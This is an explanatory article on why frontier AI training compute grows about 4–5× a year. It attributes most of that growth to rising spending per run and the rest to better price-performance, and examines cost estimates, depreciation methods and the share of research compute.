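# Rising Budgets as the Main Driver of Frontier AI Training Compute

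## What a frontier training run costs and how its growth is divided

To train a large AI model, a developer feeds data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects them slightly after each batch to improve the model's outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is its training compute. For the largest language models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers can enlarge a run by spending more money or by getting more computation for each dollar, and most of the growth has come from spending more. The exact share depends on what counts as the cost of a run and on how one divides growth between spending and computation per dollar, since the two multiply each other.

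### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers that the computer stores as a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The term also has a legal definition, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. That definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measure an amount of computation and are easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed.

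Few developers publish the compute of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it, sometimes from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* does this for iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 processors. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Chips typically reach only 30–50% of their peak in real runs because they spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed 30%. Multiplying the chip-days by the peak speed, by 0.3 and by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

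The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. For each token (word fragment), the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per active parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, applied this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. The hardware and parameter methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is only about half a year's growth when compute grows four- or fivefold a year.

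Using these methods, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run it had identified by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A frontier training run is the final training of a model that is among the most compute-intensive of its time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020, but a run of its size today would be nowhere near the top. Epoch AI uses the same rule and found that the growth rate of training compute changes little if more or fewer models are included. Unusual models affect the rate more. Epoch AI's preferred estimate for growth at the frontier after 2018 is 4.2× a year, which excludes AlphaGo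 Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3×. Epoch AI recommends "4–5× a year" as a summary for both notable and frontier models.

### The final run and the research behind it

Research compute includes the final training run, small-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, failed runs and the training of models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do,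 so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending.

Earlier estimates of the gap were smaller. Cottier and colleagues, working mostly from evidence on models of 2020 to 2022, assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The two estimates do not measure exactly the same thing, since a company's research budget also pays for work that belongs to no released model. Still, the ratio may well be rising. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a detailed tally for a set of much smaller language models, development took about 82% of the compute, compared with about half in a similar count from 2025.

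The long historical series cover final runs, the only part of developers' computing that outsiders can estimate model by model. If experiments have taken a growing share of the budget, these series understate both developers' computing bills and how fast those bills have grown.

### Two prices for one run

Suppose a company buys a cluster (AI chips, their servers and the network that joins them) for $4 billion. It expects to use the cluster for four years and writes off the price evenly, at $1 billion a year. It then trains one model on the whole cluster for three months, which is within the usual range of two to four months given by Erben and colleagues.

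The run has used three of the cluster's forty-eight months, so its share of the cluster's $4 billion price is a sixteenth, or $250 million. Adding electricity to that share gives the amortised training cost, while the full $4 billion is the cluster capital cost. Both are valid measures of what the run cost. Electricity narrows the gap between them only slightly, since it averaged 9% of the amortised total across the frontier runs that Cottier and colleagues studied.

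Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value because newer chips offer more computation for the money. Instead of writing hardware off evenly, they set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after twelve months. They calculate the cost of a run by multiplying the hardware's value at the start by the fraction of a year the run lasts, and then by 0.32 (0.14 converted to natural logarithms). For the invented cluster, this gives about $320 million if the hardware is new and about $230 million if the company waits a year before starting the run. The choice of depreciation rule therefore changes the amortised cost of a single run by a fair amount, but it has much less effect on the growth rate across many runs if one applies the same rule to all of them.

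"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates GPT-4's amortised training cost at $40 million and the purchase price of its hardware at $800 million. Across the paper's sample, the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

The amortised cost counts only the hardware that a run used up, so it is the figure to compare with the run's compute and with what the model earns. The capital cost is the money that must be found before the run can start, often by a company other than the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their spending on chips and buildings appears in their accounts as capital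 expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years. The developer's own accounts show rent. Multiplying a run's chip-hours by the hourly rental price also gives an estimate of its cost, which is on average about twice the amortised figure. Cottier and colleagues think that this overstates the cost for frontier developers, who mostly own their chips or negotiate private terms.

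### Dividing the growth

One identity connects money and compute:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The identity holds by definition, because FLOP per dollar is the run's total FLOP divided by its cost. If the invented run performed 5 × 10^26 FLOP for $250 million, it got 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. In practice, researchers usually measure this second factor separately as price-performance, which they calculate from the rated speed and inflation-adjusted price of chips. The identity then holds only approximately, because rated speed doesn't account for how busy the chips are. Epoch AI found a weak trend in utilisation, about 1.1× a year, in the 22 models with usable data.

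If spending per run grows 3× a year and price-performance 1.33×, compute grows 3 × 1.33 = 4× a year. The growth factors multiply, but the percentage increases do not add. After one year, spending has risen by 200%, price-performance by 33% and compute by 300%. The remaining 67 points of compute growth come from spending the extra dollars on better chips, so they belong to neither factor alone. Dividing 200 by 300 would give spending two-thirds of the growth, but that share depends on the period measured. Over five years at the same rates, spending grows 243-fold and compute 1,024-fold, and the same division gives spending less than a quarter.

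Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, which is the sum of 1.099 for spending and 0.288 for price-performance, with nothing left over. So the spending share is:

spending share = ln(growth in spending) ÷ ln(growth in compute) = ln 3 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 79%

| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4× | 1,024× |
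| Spending per run | 3× | 243× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.33× | 4.2× |
| Spending's share of the percentage rise | 67% | 24% |
| Spending's share in logarithms | 79% | 79% |

Researchers who lack good data on budgets can use the identity to infer spending growth from the growth of compute and price-performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on whether small developers can catch up with large ones, divides a fivefold annual growth in compute by a 1.4-fold growth in hardware performance per dollar, which gives investment growth of 3.57× a year. The spending share is then ln 3.57 ÷ ln 5, again about 79%. Any error in the compute or price-performance figure carries over into this estimate of spending. With compute growing 4× a year, a price-performance rate of 1.2× implies a spending share of 87%, and a rate of 1.5× implies 71%. Direct estimates of what runs cost are therefore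 useful, even though they are uncertain themselves.

The same growth can also be split physically, into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI did this for 63 frontier models released from 2018 on, and found that the number of chips grew about 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the length of runs 1.53×. On a log scale, these account for roughly 41%, 27% and 33% of the growth. More chips and longer runs mostly reflect higher spending, since a developer has to pay for the extra chips or the extra time on them. The physical split matches the dollar split only loosely, because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much adds to the "faster chips" part without improving price-performance, and when chips get cheaper a developer can add more of them on the same budget.

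Longer runs also raise the cost of training without raising the price of the cluster. If the company with the $4 billion cluster trains for six months instead of three, it doubles the compute and doubles the amortised cost to $500 million, without buying new hardware. This is one reason why, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the price of the leading machines has grown more slowly than the cost of training runs. Another is that some cost estimates include researchers' pay. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime, and that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027. After that, maintaining the same growth in compute will require adding chips faster and raising the capital to buy them.

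### From shares to causes

Economists have used this kind of arithmetic on whole countries since the 1950s, splitting output growth into parts due to capital and labour and a remainder they attribute largely to technology. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, calls the exercise a preliminary step towards finding the fundamental determinants of growth, and thinks it most useful where the forces behind the inputs are largely independent of those behind technology. In AI that independence is doubtful. Cheaper computation makes very large runs more worthwhile, so some of the growth in budgets may be a response to better chips, and large orders help to pay for the design of the next generation. The logarithmic split does not account for these effects and assigns all growth to one factor or the other.

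If budgets in the worked example stopped growing while price-performance kept improving at 1.33× a year, developers would need almost five years for the fourfold gain they now make in one. The 79% spending share doesn't show why budgets have grown or whether they will keep growing. It would be the same whether companies had good grounds to expect a return, were spending investors' money on a hope, or were buying every chip that factories could make.

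## How fast spending per run has grown

In the worked example, spending per run tripled every year. Published estimates of the real rate range from 2.4× to 3.5× a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies a budget by about 80 and the higher rate by about 525. The lower estimate comes from the cost model that Cottier and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in February 2025. The higher one appears on Epoch AI's dashboard with no method given, and it may not be a separate measurement.

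### How the main study prices a run

Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. They then used their top-ten rule to pick the frontier models. The first version of the study, summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered up to 45 models, and the revision covers 41. The study excludes fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting the cost of the same run twice. Because models are selected by rank, the result depends only on whether the database contains the biggest models, not on how many smaller ones it includes.

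The study's next step is to find each run's chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Some developers publish both numbers. For the others, one can estimate chip-hours by dividing the run's FLOP by the speed each chip probably reached in practice, so an error in the compute estimate carries over into the cost estimate.

To estimate the cost of a chip-hour, Cottier and colleagues collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware. For Nvidia's chips, the server multiplies the price per chip by about 1.64. The cables and switches that join the servers add another 23%, based on a reference design for a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips in which networking takes 19% of the total price (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). An Nvidia A100 that cost $15,000 in 2020 therefore cost about $30,600 once installed in a cluster. Assuming depreciation of 0.14 orders of magnitude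 a year, an hour on that chip costs about $1.13 when it is new and 82 cents a year later.

Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws on average (75% for Nvidia-type chips), an overhead for cooling and power delivery (1.1 in hyperscalers' data centres, 1.25 elsewhere), and the industrial price of electricity in the year of publication.

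Google's hardware costs are harder to estimate because it trains its models on chips of its own design, called TPUs. It rents these out but has never sold them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues took a low estimate from the cost of the parts, which leaves out Google's design spending, and a high estimate from the price of comparable Nvidia chips, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the fourth-generation TPU, these estimates are about $2,200 and $12,100. Their geometric mean is about $5,200, and it is roughly $5,000 for every earlier generation too.

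### The result and how firm it is

A log-linear fit to the 41 training costs gives a growth rate of 2.4x per year. Repeating the fit with other prices gives similar rates, with one exception.

| What Cottier and colleagues measured | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus electricity | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 |
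| Chip-hours at cloud rental prices | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 |

The interval around the main result, 2.0× to 2.9× a year, becomes much wider when compounded. Over eight years, costs would grow by a factor of 256 at the low end and about 5,000 at the high end.

The rental figures are a check on the prices in the main method but not on the chip-hours, because both methods multiply the same chip-hours by a price. For the rental version, Cottier and colleagues used the rate that cloud companies charge for a three-year commitment. Rental costs are about double the amortised ones, but they grew at nearly the same rate, which is good evidence that the growth rate does not depend on how one prices a chip-hour.

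The exception is the row without TPUs. Cottier and colleagues price Google's chips near what they cost to make and everyone else's at what Nvidia charges, which makes Google's models look cheap. In Epoch AI's table of costs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice the compute of GPT-4 (5 × 10^25 FLOP against 2.1 × 10^25) but cost less, at $30 million against $40 million. Nearly half of the 41 models ran on TPUs. The 3.0× without TPUs is arguably the better measure of how fast costs have risen at market prices, though it rests on only 22 models. The 2.4× is closer to the growth in what developers as a group actually paid.

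Cottier and colleagues think their amortised cost estimates for single models are usually right to within a factor of three or four for runs on Nvidia-type chips and a factor of five for TPUs. They could check only two models against costs reported by the developers. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with an amortised estimate of $0.8 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. The amortised method, which is the main one, was too low both times. Two small models from 2022 can't show whether it is also too low for the largest runs, but an error of the same proportion every year would not change the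 growth rate.

The method's assumptions have little effect on the estimated growth rate. Varying the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year changed the average cost by 10–15% but did not significantly change the growth rate. Shifting the assumed start of training by a month or two had a similarly small effect on costs and did not affect the growth rate.

### Where the money goes, and what researchers add

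On average, AI chips account for 44% of a run's amortised cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, networking for 17%, and electricity for the remainder. This cost excludes pay for the people who build the model.

For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues estimated a broader cost that includes experiments and the pay of research staff. They counted the contributors listed in each paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the project and that median pay was $330,000 a year, including equity. On these assumptions, staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, hardware for 47–64% and electricity for 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, has the highest staff share, and Cottier and colleagues suspect that they overestimated how much time those people spent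 on it.

The staff share of development cost barely changed between GPT-3, which had 25 listed contributors, and GPT-4, which had 284. The hardware cost of developing the model, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million over the same period. Staff costs seem to have grown about as fast as computing costs, so a series that excludes them probably shows about the right growth rate up to 2023. There is no comparable count after that.

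### The billion-dollar forecast

GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train. Cottier and colleagues forecast that, with costs growing 2.4× a year, the most expensive run would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027. That date is now a few weeks away, and no public estimate puts a run above $1 billion.

The most expensive training run on record is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million. In July 2026, a chart on Poleg's site *Old/New*, which uses Epoch AI's database, still showed a record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Taken at face value, the Grok 4 estimate is above the 2.4× trend, which gives about $300 million for July 2025.

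The two numbers were probably not calculated the same way, though. Epoch AI priced Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours once at rental rates of about $2 an hour and once by depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. For the earlier models, the rental method gave about double the other one. This suggests that Epoch AI wrote down Grok 4's chips faster than the 2024 study would have. Colossus, the xAI machine that trained Grok 4, had an estimated price of $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. Under the older formula, the chip-hours would cost about $320 million if the chips were new and about $170 million if they were two years past their release, plus $25–60 million for electricity. On this basis, Grok 4 cost roughly five to nine times as much as GPT-4, which is growth of 2.0–2.6× a year, close to the old trend.

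The trend passed $1 billion in about May 2026 if extended from $490 million at 2.4× a year. If extended from the lower figures, it gets there between autumn 2026 and spring 2027. The forecast therefore looks about right, but only the companies can confirm it. A run of that size could easily go unnoticed in their budgets, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027.

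Industry claims have been higher than the estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest run of 2024, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million at rental prices, and the total exceeds a billion dollars only if all three values are near the top of their ranges.

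### The newer figure of 3.5×

In the 5 November 2026 version of its dashboard, Epoch AI reports that training costs are "climbing by 3.5× annually". The figure appears in the introduction without a chart, uncertainty interval, starting year or method. It may come from two other numbers on the dashboard: training compute grows 5× a year, and the performance a dollar buys has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4×. The dashboard's hardware figure was lower earlier in the year. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a paper on how much a profit-seeking developer should spend on a run, took from the dashboard growth rates of 5× for compute and 1.37× for hardware efficiency, which give 3.6×.

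If Epoch AI got the 3.5× by dividing compute growth by price-performance growth, using the identity from the first section, that figure is not independent evidence about budgets. A spending share calculated from it would only restate the price-performance figure that went into it.

Woodward and Rogoyski instead describe the 3.5× as growth since 2020 in the amortised hardware and energy cost of final runs, and compare it with 2.4× since 2016. On that reading, both figures would come from the same cost model, with the 3.5× fitted to a shorter and more recent period. But the only source they cite for the 3.5× is the dashboard, which does not describe the figure that way, so this may be their own interpretation.

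Epoch AI also keeps an older page on training costs, by Cottier and Rahman (2024), with the title *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*. It still gives 2.4× a year. (Doubling every eight months would be 2.8×.) The page lists a cost for each model, so one can see what the data since 2020 would support:

- From GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, to Grok 4, which the page rounds to $500 million, the cost of the largest runs grew 2.9× a year.
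- Starting five months earlier, with OpenAI Five, a game-playing system that cost $4 million, gives 2.4× a year.
- A straight line through the logarithms of all 38 costs from 2020 onwards gives about 4.5× a year. The early entries include many cheap runs, such as a language model called LUKE at $4,000, while nearly every entry after 2022 is a run costing millions.

These data can easily produce a rate of 3.5× a year since 2020, depending on which models one includes and where one starts, so the table doesn't show how Epoch AI got that number. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is closer to the original estimate. It has costs growing 2.5× a year and expects growth of 2–3× a year to continue. Until Epoch AI publishes a method, 2.4× is much better supported, or 3.0× for runs on chips that have a market price, and the 3.5× is best treated as a restatement of how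 fast compute has grown.

### The price of the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware cost of the leading machines has risen 1.9× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.8–2.1×. The estimate covers the 57 systems that ranked in the top ten by performance when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that cost about $200 million, was the leader at the start of the period, and Colossus was the leader at the end.

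Longer runs alone are enough to explain the gap between this 1.9× rate and the 2.4× for the cost of runs. Training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and multiplying the two rates gives about 2.7×, which is more than the 2.4× to be explained. Researchers' pay explains none of the difference, because the 2.4× covers only hardware and electricity.

The 1.9× may also understate how fast AI companies' spending has grown. The sample includes both company and government machines, and the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for the public ones. Estimates that look only at the hardware behind large training runs are higher. Cottier and colleagues found 2.5× a year, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses about 3× for the cluster behind the largest run.

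The hardware used for a training run can grow faster than the largest machine while runs use only part of that machine. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. The performance required by runs grew 3.4× a year and the performance of the machines grew 3.0×, but the difference is not statistically significant. If runs come to use all of the largest machine, their hardware cost can grow no faster than the machine's, unless developers spread a run over several sites.

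These prices cover chips, servers and networking, but not the building or power supply. The paper's dataset contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. According to the paper, its cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time.

### What the estimates leave out

The cost model leaves out the data centre that houses the cluster, interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, and the purchase of training data. Even the fuller estimate for the four models leaves out operations staff. These omissions don't affect the growth rate if the missing costs have stayed in proportion to hardware costs, but nobody has published a series that would show whether they have.

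Experiments and failed runs are the largest omission. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. The estimate uses documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, which *The Information* and *The New York Times* reported. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute, whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for research and training together. The final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release, came to about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5.

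The estimate is uncertain because the documents include projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the two-year assumption is a guess. If one counts only the $1 billion in the documents, the total is $4 billion and the share of final runs rises to about 12%. Under any plausible change to these inputs, most of the compute still went to work other than final runs.

The research spending totals for the two Chinese companies are firmer because they come from listing documents. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over a year. The cost of their final runs is less certain. Hailuo 02, a video model, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final runs drops from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the shares for the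 other two companies.

The 2024 cost model could not have shown a change in the final run's share of development compute, because Cottier and colleagues applied the same multiplier, with a median of 2.2, to all four models they studied in full. That multiplier puts the final run at about 45% of development compute. They based it on a handful of cases. The developers of OPT-175B estimated that the whole project cost about twice as much as the main run. The smaller versions of GPT-3 account for at least 14% of that model's compute, and the smaller versions of BLOOM for about 63%. If the final run's share fell from around 45% for models of that generation to 10% at OpenAI in 2024, research spending grew four to five times as much as spending on final runs over that period. The two shares are measured differently, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its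 size.

Final runs can shrink while budgets grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Data on final runs alone show this as a pause in spending, although OpenAI's overall spending on compute was still rising.

Epoch AI's table of costs includes only one model from 2025, Grok 4, and none released later. It omits GPT-4.5 and every Anthropic model. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. That almost certainly reflects what companies disclose more than what they train. The leading developers stopped publishing the size of their runs while their total spending kept rising. Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The measured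 trend in spending per run therefore depends on models released up to 2024 and one estimate for 2025, and any rate quoted for 2026 is an extrapolation.

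## How much more compute a dollar buys, and the share left to spending

Budget growth of 2.4× to 3.5× a year accounts for only part of the growth in training compute, which is 4× to 5× a year. Developers also get more computation per dollar, because chip speeds have risen faster than chip prices. Estimates of this growth in price-performance range from 1.3× to 1.5× a year. Spending is therefore the larger factor, accounting for somewhere between 55% and 85% of the growth in compute. The range is so wide because measured budget growth multiplied by measured price-performance growth usually falls short of measured compute growth.

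### Measuring price-performance

Both halves of price-performance, the chip's rated speed and its price, involve choices.

The choice with the largest effect is the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The usual format was 32 bits for years, but neural networks can be trained with less precise numbers, so developers have increasingly moved to 16 bits, which take up less room on the chip and in memory. From 2017 Nvidia also built its data-centre chips with tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. According to Epoch AI, the ordinary units of Nvidia's H100 do 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while its tensor cores do 990 trillion 16-bit ones, about fifteen times as many. Across the chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the average gain from this switch was about eightfold.

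Measuring only 32-bit speed misses the gain from lower-precision formats. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, 32-bit speed rose about sixfold, or 1.3× a year, while the best 16-bit speed rose 52-fold, or 1.8× a year. *Trends in GPU price performance*, an earlier estimate, used 32-bit speeds. In a comment on it, one of its authors later conceded that this was "just not the right thing to look at", though he still thought most progress came from investment.

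Comparing chips across number formats can overstate progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that AI chips improved a thousandfold in eight years, or 2.4× a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that it compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 one. Number formats can't keep getting shorter forever, so a rate that includes these reductions is a poor guide to future progress.

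Prices are also uncertain because Nvidia typically announces no official price for its top chips, and large buyers negotiate their own. Most studies therefore use a release price pieced together from press reports and resellers. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of their chips because they could not find such a price. The alternative is to estimate the average price buyers paid, weighting each chip by the number sold. Release prices show the best available offer, while average prices show what the industry's money bought, which improves only when buyers switch to the newer chip.

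Finally, one can price the bare chip or the whole server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory and links between the chips, but this choice seems to matter less. Cottier and colleagues found that an eight-chip Nvidia server cost 1.54 times as much as its chips alone in the P100 generation and 1.66 times as much in the A100 generation four years later. That rise lowers annual growth in price-performance by only about two percentage points. Most of these measures leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about its own chart, but electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of a run.

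### Four estimates

*Trends in machine learning hardware* found that 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 1.38× a year, with a range of 1.26× to 1.51×. It covered 33 chips and used release prices where they existed. For chips that are only available to rent, such as Google's, it estimated prices from cloud rates, assuming the cloud company kept a 40% margin. The cost model of Cottier and colleagues uses the same rate, equal to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, for depreciation, so its estimates of training costs already include an estimate of how fast chips improve.

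A year later, Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found a slightly lower rate for leading data-centre chips. To make prices comparable, Epoch AI divided the release price of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusted the result with a price index for the data industry.

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year and release prices grew 15%, so performance per dollar grew 41%, compared with 31% at 32 bits. They give two reasons why their 16-bit rate is higher than Epoch AI's 30%. Epoch AI's hardware data cover about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few AI developers use. Epoch AI also tracks tensor cores and ordinary units as separate series, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues join them because the two compete for the same space on the chip. The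 joined series spreads the one-time jump from the arrival of tensor cores over eighteen years. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so the rate would be a few points higher in constant dollars.

| Estimate | Price | Speed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, 2024 | Release price, server divided by eight | 16-bit or 32-bit | 1.30× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Release price, or cloud price if none | 32-bit | 1.38× |
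| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Release price of the chip, not adjusted for inflation | 16-bit | 1.41× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average price paid for the chip | Operations times bits | 1.49× |

The highest figure, 1.49× a year since 2023, has a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Epoch AI calculated it from quarterly sales of 24 chips:

performance per dollar in a quarter = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

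Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The comparison uses the price that outside customers paid for Nvidia's chips. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper because it excludes a chip seller's margin. Partly for this reason, Google's sixth-generation TPU delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip.

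Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024 it rose only about 6% a year, since nearly all the new spending went to the H100 and its close relatives. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which made up 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. An exponential curve fits such a series badly. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 1.40× a year.

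Some of the late gain may also be of little use for training. Epoch AI rates the GB300, the newer Blackwell chip, about a third higher per dollar than the GB200, yet the two have the same 16-bit speed. The difference probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB300 does unusually fast. Developers often train at higher precision because very coarse numbers reduce accuracy. If the GB300 is counted as no better per dollar than the GB200, growth between the first and last quarters falls from 1.40× to 1.33× a year. A rate of 1.3× to 1.4× is therefore a reasonable summary for training, and 1.5× is plausible for the years since 2023.

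### The spending share

The logarithmic formula from the first section gives quite different spending shares for three pairs of published rates. The last column shows how fast FLOP per dollar must have risen if both rates are right, calculated as compute growth divided by spending growth.

| Compute growth per year | Spending growth per year | Spending share | FLOP per dollar, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
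| 4× | 3× | 79% | 1.33× |
| 4.4× | 2.4× | 59% | 1.83× |
| 5× | 3.5× | 78% | 1.43× |

The 3× and 4× are round numbers close to two measured ones, 3.0× for the cost of runs on chips other than Google's and 4.2× for the compute of frontier models. With the measured values, the share left to spending is 77%.

The 59% share combines the main cost estimate of Cottier and colleagues with Epoch AI's compute growth rate for notable models since 2010. The cost estimate covers only frontier models up to 2023, while the compute growth rate covers 428 models of every size. Epoch AI's headline growth rate is 4.4×, but the regression table beneath it gives 4.7× (4.3–5.2×), which would lower the share to 57%.

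The 78% comes from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. It agrees well with the 79%, but the agreement is weak support because the 3.5× may not be an independent measurement of budgets.

Only one pair takes its spending rate from a published cost model covering all frontier developers, and that pair gives spending the lowest share. The share is low because the pair implies that FLOP per dollar grew 1.83× a year, much faster than any estimate of price-performance growth.

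### The part that neither rate explains

Spending growth of 2.4× a year and price-performance growth of 1.35× a year would together multiply training compute by 3.2 each year. The measured growth of 4.4× a year is 1.36 times that 3.2×, and the 5× a year for recent language models is 1.54 times it. On a log scale, spending accounts for 59% of the 4.4× growth, price-performance for 20% and something else for the remaining 21%.

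Much of the disagreement over the spending share comes from how this remainder is counted. The table divides the growth rate of costs by that of compute, which counts the remainder as better value for money and gives 59%. Inferring spending from compute and price-performance counts it as spending and gives 80%. Longer runs can't explain the remainder, because the amortised cost already includes every hour of chip time.

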